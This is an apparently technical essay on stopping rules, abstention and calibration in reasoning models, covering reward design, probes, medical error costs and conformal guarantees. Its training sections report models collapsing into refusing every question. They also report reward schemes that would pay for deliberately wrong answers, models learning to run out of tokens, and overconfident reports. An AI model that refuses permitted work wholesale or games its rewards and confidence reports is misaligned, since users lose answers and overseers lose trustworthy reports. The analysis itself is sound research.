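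Thinking time did increase with difficulty. Opus took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones. It chose the best action in 88% of the hard cases, compared with 17% to 28% for models with thinking turned off. Thinking longer about harder decisions is usually sensible, but under a short deadline it makes the hardest decisions the most likely to come too late.

Software outside the model can recover part of the loss by requesting two answers at once, one with thinking and one without, and using the one without thinking if the other is late. When Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded Haiku answers at five deadlines, it earned 0.0077 more per decision than the better single mode at each deadline, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. In a live trial at the two shortest deadlines, the gain was 0.0125, with an interval that just included zero.

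## Stopping without an answer

A model that can't solve a problem doesn't have to guess. It can decline, ask for missing information, or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Abstention of this kind adds a third action to the stopping problem. If abstaining earns a fixed reward $a$, the Bellman equation for a chain of thought becomes

$$V(s) = \max\{\,p(s),\; a,\; \mathbb{E}[V(s') - \lambda \ell \mid s]\,\}.$$

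A right answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Setting $a = 0.5$ makes handing the question over worth half as much as answering it correctly, perhaps because a person will solve it but their time uses up half the benefit. A model should then abstain if its forced answer is 30% likely to be right and it has no prospect of improving those odds.

### A rule for quitting partway

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, studies a simpler version of this problem. The language model decides when to answer, and a separate rule decides only whether to let it continue. After every token, the rule estimates $q$, the probability that the chain will end with a correct answer if nothing interrupts it. The first time $q$ falls below $a$, the rule ends the chain and abstains.

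The estimate comes from a probe, a small two-layer neural network that reads the model's internal activations. The probe's training data comes from complete solutions the model writes to problems with known answers. A program labels every prefix of a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Similar prefixes can get different labels because their solutions end differently, so the probe does best by predicting the share of such prefixes that lead to a right answer.

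Predicting whether a chain will end correctly has an advantage over judging its current answer, because the chain can recover from a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues inserted false error announcements, most answers forced after them were wrong, but nearly all the chains that continued still ended correctly. An accurate $q$ would have stayed high, so the rule would have let those chains continue.

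Davidov and colleagues prove several results for a rule that uses the exact value of $q$. The rule never does worse than a model that never abstains, because it replaces continuations worth less than $a$ with $a$ and keeps the others unchanged. It does strictly better if $q$ can ever fall below $a$. It also never does worse than deciding from the question alone, since it makes the same decision at the start and can still abstain later.

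The guarantee is weaker against a rule that decides once, at some later token. The dynamic rule is guaranteed to do at least as well only if no chain that falls below $a$ before that token has climbed back above $a$ by then. If some chains recover, the guarantee shrinks by the expected recovery surplus, the paper's term for the average amount by which recovered chains exceed $a$ at the later token.

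By a further theorem, the rule is optimal among all policies that may abstain, provided that the language model is already the best possible one without abstention. But such a model would answer correctly whenever any sequence of tokens contains a correct answer. Its $q$ would stay at 1 or 0 from the first token, so the rule would abstain immediately or never. This assumption removes the stopping problem, as does an assumption in Arora and Zanette's proof about length penalties.

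### The value of waiting before abstaining

For a real model, $q$ changes along the way, and the rule can quit too early. Suppose that an attempt has a 40% chance of success and that abstaining pays 0.5. The rule quits and earns 0.5. But suppose the next step will reveal whether the attempt has succeeded, as when the model substitutes its solution back into an equation. If it has, the model answers and earns 1. If it hasn't, the model can still abstain. Before token costs, waiting is therefore worth

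$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7.$$

The rule loses 0.2, which equals the recovery surplus. In 40% of cases, $q$ jumps from 0.4 to 1, which is 0.5 above the abstention reward, so the surplus is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. A cruder rule that checks only once, after the revealing step, would earn the full 0.7.

Davidov and colleagues first derive the correct comparison, in which the value of continuing includes the chance to abstain later. Their rule then mistakenly replaces this value with $q$, the value of continuing without that chance. In an appendix, they argue that the rule satisfies the correct comparison anyway, but they leave out the reward for abstaining at a later step, and the example above is a counterexample to their claim.

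The paper's objective also doesn't penalize token use, which makes the problem worse. If $q$ is exact, the only advantage quitting partway can have over thinking to the end and deciding just before answering is that it saves tokens, and this objective doesn't count that saving. For chains that never fall below $a$, both approaches give the same result. For the others, quitting early earns $a$, while deciding at the end earns at least $a$, and more if any of them recover.

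A penalty per token limits how long it is worth continuing. Even a step that revealed everything would add only $q(1-a)$ to the value of abstaining now, so a rule that chooses between continuing and abstaining should use at most $q(1-a)/\lambda$ further tokens on average. With a penalty of 0.00005 per token, this limit is 4,000 tokens in the example. If the chance of success had fallen to 2%, it would be 200. Quitting at the first crossing is nearly right when $a$ is small, because $q$ is very small by the time the rule acts.

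### Results on mathematics problems

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which have about 4 and 7 billion parameters. Without abstaining, Phi-3 correctly answered 16% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench, and Qwen 43%. With the threshold set so that the models abstained on 90% of the problems, Phi-3 was right on 64% of those it answered, compared with 34% for the best baseline, and Qwen was right on 91%, compared with 75%.

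These percentages don't count the right answers lost by abstaining. With abstention, Phi-3 answers ten out of 100 problems and gets about six right, whereas it would get 16 right if it answered them all. Abstaining this often is better than always answering if a handover is worth more than about 0.11 of a right answer for Phi-3, or 0.38 for Qwen, which is more accurate to begin with.

The baselines decided either from the question alone or after 100 tokens, a position the researchers call arbitrary. None waited until the end of the chain, so the experiment doesn't test the alternative that performs best when token use doesn't matter. Stopping early still saved a substantial number of tokens. At 90% abstention, the dynamic rule saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as a probe that decided before the model had written anything, and at 10% abstention it saved 63% to 86% as many.

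The probe also worked almost as well when trained on GSM8K and used on OlympiadBench, or the reverse, so it seems to detect general signs of failure. But both models are small and write much shorter solutions than current reasoning models, and $q$ can dip and recover many more times in a chain of 20,000 tokens.

### Questions with missing premises

Some questions have no right answer. If a problem asks how far someone runs in a week but leaves out the number of sprints, more thinking can't supply that number. Once it is clear that the number is missing, the model should stop and either identify what is missing or give an answer in terms of it.

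In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether early-2025 reasoning models did this. They made four sets of unanswerable questions: 50 formulas with undefined variables, 300 elementary word problems whose final question came from a different problem, 582 GSM8K problems with one number removed, and 58 MATH-500 problems with a necessary condition removed. GPT-4o judged whether each response identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing information. The table compares complete GSM8K problems with their incomplete versions.

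| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (no reasoning training) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and most of them abstained less often than the ordinary models. OpenAI's o1 was an exception, with the highest abstention rate in the table. On the formulas, where the missing number is obvious, o1 abstained 78% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 6%.

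The models had usually suspected that the question was unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed this doubt in 95.5% of its chains on the incomplete GSM8K problems, on average by the second paragraph, but then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. However, such a doubt is weaker evidence than actually identifying what makes the question unsolvable. If a model expresses the same doubt about many solvable problems, it has good reason to check further before giving up.

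### What newer models do

By 2026, many models still didn't act on such doubts. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that leading open and closed models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognized that information was missing in 52.9% of its chains but abstained in only 21.1%.

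*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) compared open reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters with people and with versions of the same models that had no reasoning training. The test questions included mathematics problems with a missing value and a broader set of unanswerable questions. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while the versions without reasoning training were better at abstaining.

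The reasoning models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of a chain. Their chains were probably longer on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but the difference was much smaller than in 2025. The four models that the researchers later trained averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. The warning in the prompt may explain some of this improvement.

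The 83 people in the analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and they recognized the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did. But the format favoured the people. They chose between two buttons, one of which marked the question as not definitively answerable, while the models had to raise the problem in their own words.

Reasoning training doesn't make this failure inevitable. Arena, a company that compares AI models, measured how often models notice that a question is nonsense. OpenAI's models improved from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4, and Google's from 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude models from late 2025 challenged more than 70% of such prompts, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. In several model families, turning on reasoning lowered the detection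 rate. All of these models are older than GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5, and the test used nonsensical questions rather than sensible ones with a number missing.

### Why ordinary rewards discourage abstention

In basic RLVR, abstaining gets zero reward, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Since the reward doesn't penalize long outputs either, a model should keep searching as long as it has any chance of finding the answer, and then guess.

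Under GRPO, this incentive steadily pushes the model away from abstaining. In the earlier example with two right responses out of eight, an abstention among the other six would score −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. If no response is right, every score is zero, so the update favors neither abstaining nor guessing. Training on answerable questions can therefore make abstention less likely but never more likely, and because the model uses the same parameters for every question, it can also become less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones.

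This behavior can also pass from one model to another. Fan, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas. The model then wrote longer responses to GSM8K problems, especially incomplete ones, and abstained less often.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of the reward by comparing two versions. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. When rewards are normalized within a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, both responses score zero under the first version, while under the second the abstention scores +1 and the wrong answer −1.

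With the first reward, abstention soon almost disappeared. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved documents then answered 60.3% of the questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly. With the second reward, it abstained on 24%, wrong answers fell by about half to 19.4%, and right answers fell by less than four points to 56.6%.

Under the second reward, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A larger penalty for errors should raise this threshold. But neither reward depends on the number of tokens used, so a model that thinks for 10,000 tokens before saying "I don't know" gets the same reward as one that says so immediately.

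### Rewards for abstaining early

Tsvilodub and colleagues add a charge for the thinking that follows the discovery of a gap. A second language model finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If that is sentence $k$ in a chain of $n$, the reward is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correctness} - 0.5 \times \frac{n-k}{n},$$

where correctness is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention. If a model notices the gap at sentence 25 and abstains after 100, it earns 0.625. If it abstains after 30, it earns about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that training mostly shortened the chains instead.

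The average chain on unanswerable questions fell from 1,261 tokens to 591, and abstention improved by 17.5 percentage points in the paper's results (its abstract gives 14.7%). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. An ordinary length penalty cut the chains to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points. Rewarding correctness alone, with justified abstentions counted as correct, also made the models abstain more reliably but barely shortened their chains, so the reward for abstaining seems to reduce guessing while the paper's extra penalty cuts needless thinking.

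Gu and colleagues instead make the model classify a question as answerable or unanswerable before it starts solving, and abstain immediately if the question is unanswerable. Training rewards classifications that match what the model then does and penalizes abstention on complete questions. For the Qwen3 model, abstention on incomplete questions rose from 21.1% to 72.4%, and the average response to them shrank from 2,839 tokens to 343. Accuracy on complete questions fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. If a justified abstention counts as much as a correct answer, the method gives a net gain when more than about 7% of questions are incomplete.

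Much of the gain didn't require training. Prompting the model to check first for missing information raised abstention to 65.8%, slightly more than the 63.6% reached by reinforcement learning without the separate verdict. Like any decision at a fixed position, judging first can miss gaps that become visible only during the solution. A model that has declared a question answerable also earns no reward for correctness if it then abstains.

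When a problem is missing a premise, a model can usefully ask for it or give a conditional answer instead of declining. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) trains models on 120,000 such problems and rewards all three responses. If a problem asks how far someone runs each week in 60-metre sprints over three sessions, but omits the number of sprints per session, a conditional answer would be 180 metres times that number.

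### When training collapses into refusal

Rewarding abstention can also make models abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained with the +1, 0, −1 reward often started to abstain on every question. Once all responses in a group are abstentions, their scores are all zero and learning stops.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. If a model is wrong often enough that answering everything loses reward on average, training lowers its probability of answering. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, that probability also falls on questions it would answer correctly. The reward gradient contains the factor $h(1-h)$, as in the earlier calculation for the closing token, but here $h$ is the probability of answering. The gradient therefore vanishes as $h$ approaches zero. The usual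 safeguard is a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, but its gradient contains the same factor and vanishes too.

In an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model's median probability of answering 500 questions that it usually got right fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. As a model stops answering, its average reward rises from negative towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

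GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for errors. If only one response in a group of eight gives an answer and the rest abstain, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer a score of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 should train a model to answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but when answers are this rare, GRPO trains it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

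Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and learns to report its confidence $c$. The reward for the report is $1 - (Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an honest report receives the highest average reward. On its own, this reward could favor deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right would receive 0.79 on average for an honest report, but it would receive 1 by deliberately answering incorrectly and reporting zero confidence. A separate reward for correctness, with a weight above 1, removes that incentive.

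The user then sets a confidence threshold for abstaining and can change it without retraining the model. With this approach, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the test questions and reached 94% accuracy. *Knowing When to Quit* also keeps abstention out of the language model's training, but its probe updates the estimate at every token. Che and colleagues instead read the confidence from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it starts reasoning.

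## What stopping rules mean for high-stakes questions

In most of the calculations so far, a wrong answer earned 0, the same as no answer. In medicine or engineering, a wrong answer can do far more harm than a right one does good. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $K$, and abstaining earns 0. A forced answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth

$$p - K(1-p) = (1+K)p - K.$$

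### How the error cost changes the rule

Raising $p$ by $g$ raises this value by $(1+K)g$. If the model has to answer either way, further thinking with a total token penalty of $C$ is therefore worthwhile when

$$g > \frac{C}{1+K}.$$

If the model may abstain, answering now is better than abstaining when $p > K/(1+K)$. The table uses a penalty of 0.05, which is 0.00005 per token for 1,000 tokens.

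| Loss from a wrong answer, $K$ | Gain in accuracy that justifies 1,000 more tokens | Chance of being right needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 0% |
| 1 | 2.5 points | 50% |
| 9 | 0.5 points | 90% |
| 99 | 0.05 points | 99% |
| 999 | 0.005 points | 99.9% |

For a model that must answer, raising $K$ from 0 to 99 has the same effect as dividing the token price by 100. If the answer it would give now is 99% likely to be right, the average number of further tokens worth spending rises from at most 200 to at most 20,000.

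The option to abstain changes which thinking is useful. With $K = 99$ and an answer that is 90% likely to be right, answering now is worth −9, so abstaining is better. Suppose a 1,000-token check has an 80% chance of passing. A pass would make the answer 99.5% likely to be right, and a fail would lower that to 52%. The model would answer only after a pass, so the check is worth $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.05 = 0.35$, after subtracting 0.05 for the tokens. If a pass raised the probability only to 98.5%, the model would abstain whatever the result, so the check would waste tokens.

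Abstention also limits how long thinking can be worthwhile. The best possible outcome is 1 and abstaining guarantees 0, so if each token deducts 0.00005, the model should never use more than 20,000 further tokens on average, however high the stakes. If it had to answer, using up to 200,000 further tokens could be worthwhile from the same 90% prefix.

A model trained with a fixed trade-off between tokens and errors will stop too early when errors do more harm than the trade-off assumes, especially on questions that look easy. Suppose an answer is 96% likely to be right and a 1,000-token check would correct every mistake. If wrong answers carry no penalty ($K = 0$), the check adds 0.04 to the expected reward but its tokens subtract 0.05, so the model learns to skip it. With $K = 99$, the same check adds 4. On a question where the model is 50% sure and the check would raise accuracy by 20 points,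 the check is worth running at either value of $K$. Token penalties that apply only to right answers make the problem worse, because they require the largest gain from checking when the model is already likely to be right.

A model trained on correctness alone, with no length penalty, has a different weakness, which is that it has learned to guess instead of abstaining. It has no reason to stop early, because if it must answer and token use carries no penalty, the stopping point that maximizes accuracy is best for every $K$. Stating the stakes in the prompt may not correct either weakness, since models adjusted little to point values in the exam experiments.

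### Putting a price on errors

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) expresses this trade-off in dollars. It scores a model by adding up its running cost and the prices of the user's waiting time, each error and each abstention. The price of an error is what the user would pay to avoid one.

For a wrong medical diagnosis, they estimate this price from malpractice data. A successful claim pays about $500,000, two thirds of suits follow a genuine error, a doctor faces about one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, and perhaps one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the expected payout per error is

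$$500{,}000 \times \frac{(2/3)\times(1/100{,}000)}{1/100} \approx 333 \text{ dollars}.$$

The paper's text gives this as "about $1,000". Both figures measure the doctor's liability rather than the patient's harm, because by these numbers only one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit.

The researchers then compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 500 of the hardest MATH problems. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. If waiting time is ignored, they were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01, according to the abstract, or $0.20, according to the results section. Even the higher figure is low, since an error that only requires someone to redo five minutes of work costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour. When waiting cost $10 a minute, the break-even cost of an error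 rose to $10, according to the introduction, or $100, according to the results section.

The same arithmetic applies to a single stretch of thinking. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens cost one cent. If an error costs $333, spending that cent breaks even when it lowers the chance of an error by 0.003 percentage points. If someone also has to wait 20 seconds, and their time is valued at the $33.54 an hour that Sun and colleagues used, the required reduction rises to about 0.06 percentage points. For most professional work, the waiting costs more than the tokens, and both cost little compared with an error.

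Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful work should usually pick the most powerful model available. This holds only where the stronger model makes fewer costly mistakes. If each wrong diagnosis costs $333, a model that gets 10% of them wrong loses an average of about $33 per question, and more thinking reduces that loss only if it prevents errors. The models they studied, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, as are the prices. A more recent framework, *RADE* (2026), gives each kind of failure its own probability and cost, so an unsafe clinical suggestion can count for more than a privacy disclosure or an ordinary factual error.

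### Confidence that rises without accuracy

Applying the threshold $K/(1+K)$ requires knowing $p$. A model is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and even the newest models can be poorly calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked AI agents how sure they were of their answers. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. With $K = 9$, an answer would be worth +0.80 on average if the 98% were accurate, but at 82% accuracy it is worth −0.80.

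The gap can be much larger on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model predicted its chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average prediction was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%). Its ranking was still useful, because a solved problem had a higher prediction than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Such a ranking helps to decide which problems to spend tokens on first, but it can't show that an answer is more than 99% likely to be correct.

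Whether longer thinking improves calibration depends on whether it improves the answers. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that calibration improved with deeper reasoning when accuracy also improved. Once accuracy levelled off, confidence kept rising and calibration got worse. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) shows that calibration can improve even when a model gets no better at judging its uncertainty. With heavy reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 46.1% to 73.9%, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank from 49.3 points to 24.5. These figures imply that its average confidence rose from 95.4% to 98.4%, so the gap shrank only because more of its answers were right.

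*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gives an example of the second case. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to judge how confident experts were in statements from reports by the UN's climate panel. It overstated their confidence by 6 points without thinking and by 21.3 points with a budget of 384 thinking tokens. On a second set of expert assessments, the overstatement grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points.

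*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It scored 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. Guessing at random with 25% confidence gives 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Part of the improvement over low effort may come from accuracy rather than calibration, because the Brier score also falls when a confident model becomes more accurate.

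*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that stated confidence tracked the actual chance of being right more closely in reasoning models, with an average correlation of 0.94 for five of them and 0.48 for other models. But overconfidence grew as questions became harder, so a confidence threshold that works on routine questions can be too low for difficult ones.

### Errors that more checking leaves in place

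Even a perfectly calibrated model may be unable to reach 99%. Suppose 90% of a model's first answers are right, 8% contain slips that each check catches half the time, and 2% rest on a misreading that every check repeats. After $n$ checks find nothing wrong, the chance that the answer is right is

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.08 \times 0.5^{n} + 0.02}.$$

This is 96.8% after three checks and can never exceed 97.8%, so with $K = 99$ the model should abstain no matter how long it could think. If it knows about the 2%, it should abstain before running any checks.

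The evidence for such errors is mostly anecdotal. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, the Llama model gave the same wrong answer to a syllogism with full confidence, both without reasoning and with light reasoning. Heavy reasoning corrected some errors of this kind, so an error that survives a few checks may still be correctable.

Missing facts set a clearer limit, because a model that doesn't know how common a condition is can't work it out by thinking longer. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, each with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its effort setting. Higher effort widened the intervals slightly but didn't consistently improve accuracy or coverage.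 On percentages from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

In a small test by Hobor and colleagues, web search made the models' estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error grew by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's shrank by about half, though with only 32 matched questions this could be chance. The statistics came from raw survey data and had not been published, so the searches probably returned related numbers that misled the stronger models. Search might work much better for a published drug dose.

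*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models made up more facts than ordinary models. The survey only covers work up to June 2025, so it includes none of the current models.

### Thinking length and errors in medicine

Medical studies repeatedly find that wrong answers come with longer reasoning. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters when it was wrong about a case and 3,648 when it was right, though the test statistics imply only about seven wrong answers. *Medmarks* (2026), a much broader set of medical benchmarks, found the same pattern across model sizes and developers. Both results compare answers to different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain them. One model in *Medmarks* also hit the 32,000-token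 limit on 13% of its responses, so some of its long failures were responses cut off before it finished.

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) controls for difficulty better. It sorts questions about clinical text by the length of the model's reasoning and compares accuracy with and without reasoning on the same questions. The relative loss from reasoning grew with length for all four models, none of which was a reasoning model. But part of this trend could come from how the study calculates the loss. It divides each drop in accuracy by the accuracy without reasoning, which is lower on hard questions. A four-point drop is therefore a 5% loss from 80 but a 10% loss from 40.

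Longer thinking can overturn a right answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a model correctly chose the vagus when asked directly for the longest cranial nerve. When it reasoned first, it chose the trigeminal nerve, arguing that its three divisions might together be longer. In another case, it identified colchicine as the treatment for acute gout, then rejected it after considering side effects. The paper selected these examples from cases in which reasoning did harm, so they don't show how often this happens.

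This evidence supports using the length of a model's reasoning as a warning, but it doesn't show that a medical model should stop sooner. A hospital could send every answer with unusually long reasoning to a doctor. That would work even if longer reasoning goes with more errors only because harder questions lead to both. It would miss errors that the model makes quickly and with confidence.

### Rewards that charge for errors

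A developer can account for the stakes in training by deducting $K$ for each wrong answer. The usual reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer corresponds to $K = 1$ and an answering threshold of 50%. *TIAR* (2026) raises the reward for abstaining on questions that the model usually fails, but this reward falls to zero at a 50% success rate, so the threshold stays at 50%.

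*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested different rewards for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. With the highest reward, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, and it replied "I don't know" to 41%. It answered about 49% correctly, so roughly one in six of the answers it gave was still wrong. The same reward made a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstain on every question.

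Because stakes differ between users, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the required accuracy in the prompt. For a target $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$, which is 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Earlier attempts had failed because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the size of the penalty, so He and colleagues removed that division. To keep large penalties from dominating training, they multiplied all rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$, which doesn't change the threshold, and gradually raised $b$ from 0 to 1.

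A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then abstained more often as the target rose. Between targets of 10% and 90%, its abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with earlier methods hardly changed, so this is progress, but it is not enough for the stakes in the prompt. With $K = 9$, answering 51% of questions at 81% accuracy earns about −0.46 per question, while abstaining on everything would earn 0. Training also covered targets only up to 90%, so the results provide little evidence about a 99% target.

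Under a hard token limit, penalizing wrong answers can teach a model not to finish. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, trained Qwen3-8B with a limit of 4,096 tokens, once with a reward for right answers only and once with an added penalty of 1 for wrong ones. When a group of responses contains wrong and unfinished ones but no right ones, the first reward gives them all a score of zero. The second gives the unfinished responses a positive score, so training makes the model more likely to run out of tokens. On average, training has this effect on every question where fewer than half of the submitted answers are right. With a penalty of $K = 99$, it would have this effect wherever fewer than 99% are right.

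On competition problems from the DAPO set, training with a penalty for errors cut wrong answers from 18.9% to 10.2% of all questions. But right answers also fell, from 41.4% to 29.4%, and unfinished responses rose from 36.1% to 58.2%. At the stakes used in training, the model trained without the penalty scored higher, averaging 0.225 per question compared with 0.192. The model trained with the penalty does better only when the penalty for an error is more than about 1.4 times the reward for a right answer.

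Chen and Li therefore train the model only to solve problems and decide afterwards which answers to release. In a similar approach, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model to report its confidence, rewarding both right answers and honest confidence reports, much as Che and colleagues do. After training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured within bands of confidence, fell from 38.3 points to 4.9, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. A small average gap doesn't show that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

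### Stopping rules with statistical guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits some kind of error, even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Chen and Li give each answer an uncertainty score based on its least probable tokens. They then set the cutoff so that at most a fixed number of wrong answers would pass on a set of calibration questions with known answers. With 300 questions and a target of 6.5%, the method lets through at most 18 wrong answers. If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, the expected share that get a wrong answer past the cutoff is at most $19/301$, or 6.3%.

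On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 30.3% of all questions to 5.8%, and its right answers from 29.3% to 16.7%. That met the target, but the model answered only 22.5% of the questions, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong. Because abstentions count as harmless under the guarantee, it can hold even when the answers users receive are unreliable.

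A limit on errors among released answers is harder to prove. Certifying an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 answered calibration questions without a mistake, even for a single fixed rule, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. When Chen and Li tried to certify such a limit on Omni-MATH, they succeeded in 3 of 72 cases, all with a permitted error rate of 30%.

The guarantee on early stopping from Dong and colleagues limits only the share of questions that a model gets wrong because it stopped early. If full thinking gets 24% of questions wrong, as it did for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a rule with a 5% limit may leave up to 29% wrong. To check the limit, an operator needs to let the model think to the end on a sample of questions with known answers, since the limit can't be checked from the answers that users receive.

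*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh et al., 2026) controls two kinds of mistake with separate thresholds. The model stops and answers when its confidence passes an upper threshold, and gives up when its confidence does not rise fast enough. The second threshold saves the most tokens when many questions are too hard for the model. In tests on AIME problems, the method kept both risks below their targets using 50 calibration questions.

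The method can understate the harm of giving up too early on a high-stakes question. It measures the loss as the share of remaining steps at which a forced answer would have been right. If the right answer would have appeared only at the last of 100 remaining steps, giving up counts as a loss of 0.01, although the user never gets that answer. The method can thus meet its target while giving up on many problems that need long thinking. Wang and colleagues also assume that risk only rises or only falls as a threshold increases, and they tested the method only on mathematics and science.

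*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) needs no labelled questions, but its guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It limits the chance of falsely detecting a change in the monitored signal, but not the chance that stopping at a detected change gives a wrong answer.

All the methods that use labelled questions depend on new questions resembling them. Chen and Li set cutoffs for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on DAPO. On Omni-MATH, those cutoffs let through every finished answer, and wrong answers reached 9.8% and 12.8% at the two token limits, against a target of 6.5%. When Dong and colleagues transferred rules between benchmarks, the worst rule lost 50.8% of questions instead of the permitted 5%. Most changes in real use are smaller than a move from one benchmark to another, but a hospital that starts treating a new group of patients may not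 notice that its guarantee no longer holds.

### Rare expensive questions

An average guarantee can fail on the questions where errors do the most harm, even when nothing has changed. Suppose 990 of 1,000 questions are routine, with $K = 1$, and ten are critical, with $K = 999$. A rule that keeps wrong answers to 1% of all questions allows ten errors on any of the questions. The total loss is 10 if all ten errors fall on routine questions, but 9,990 if the model gets every critical question wrong.

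The second pattern is plausible because critical cases are often unusual. A random calibration set of 300 questions would contain three critical ones on average and none about 5% of the time, so it provides almost no evidence about them. A separate guarantee for critical questions would solve the problem in principle. But with $K = 999$ the model should answer only when it is 99.9% likely to be right, and certifying that accuracy takes 2,995 critical questions answered without a mistake. If one question in 100 is critical, an operator would need to label about 300,000 random questions to find that many.

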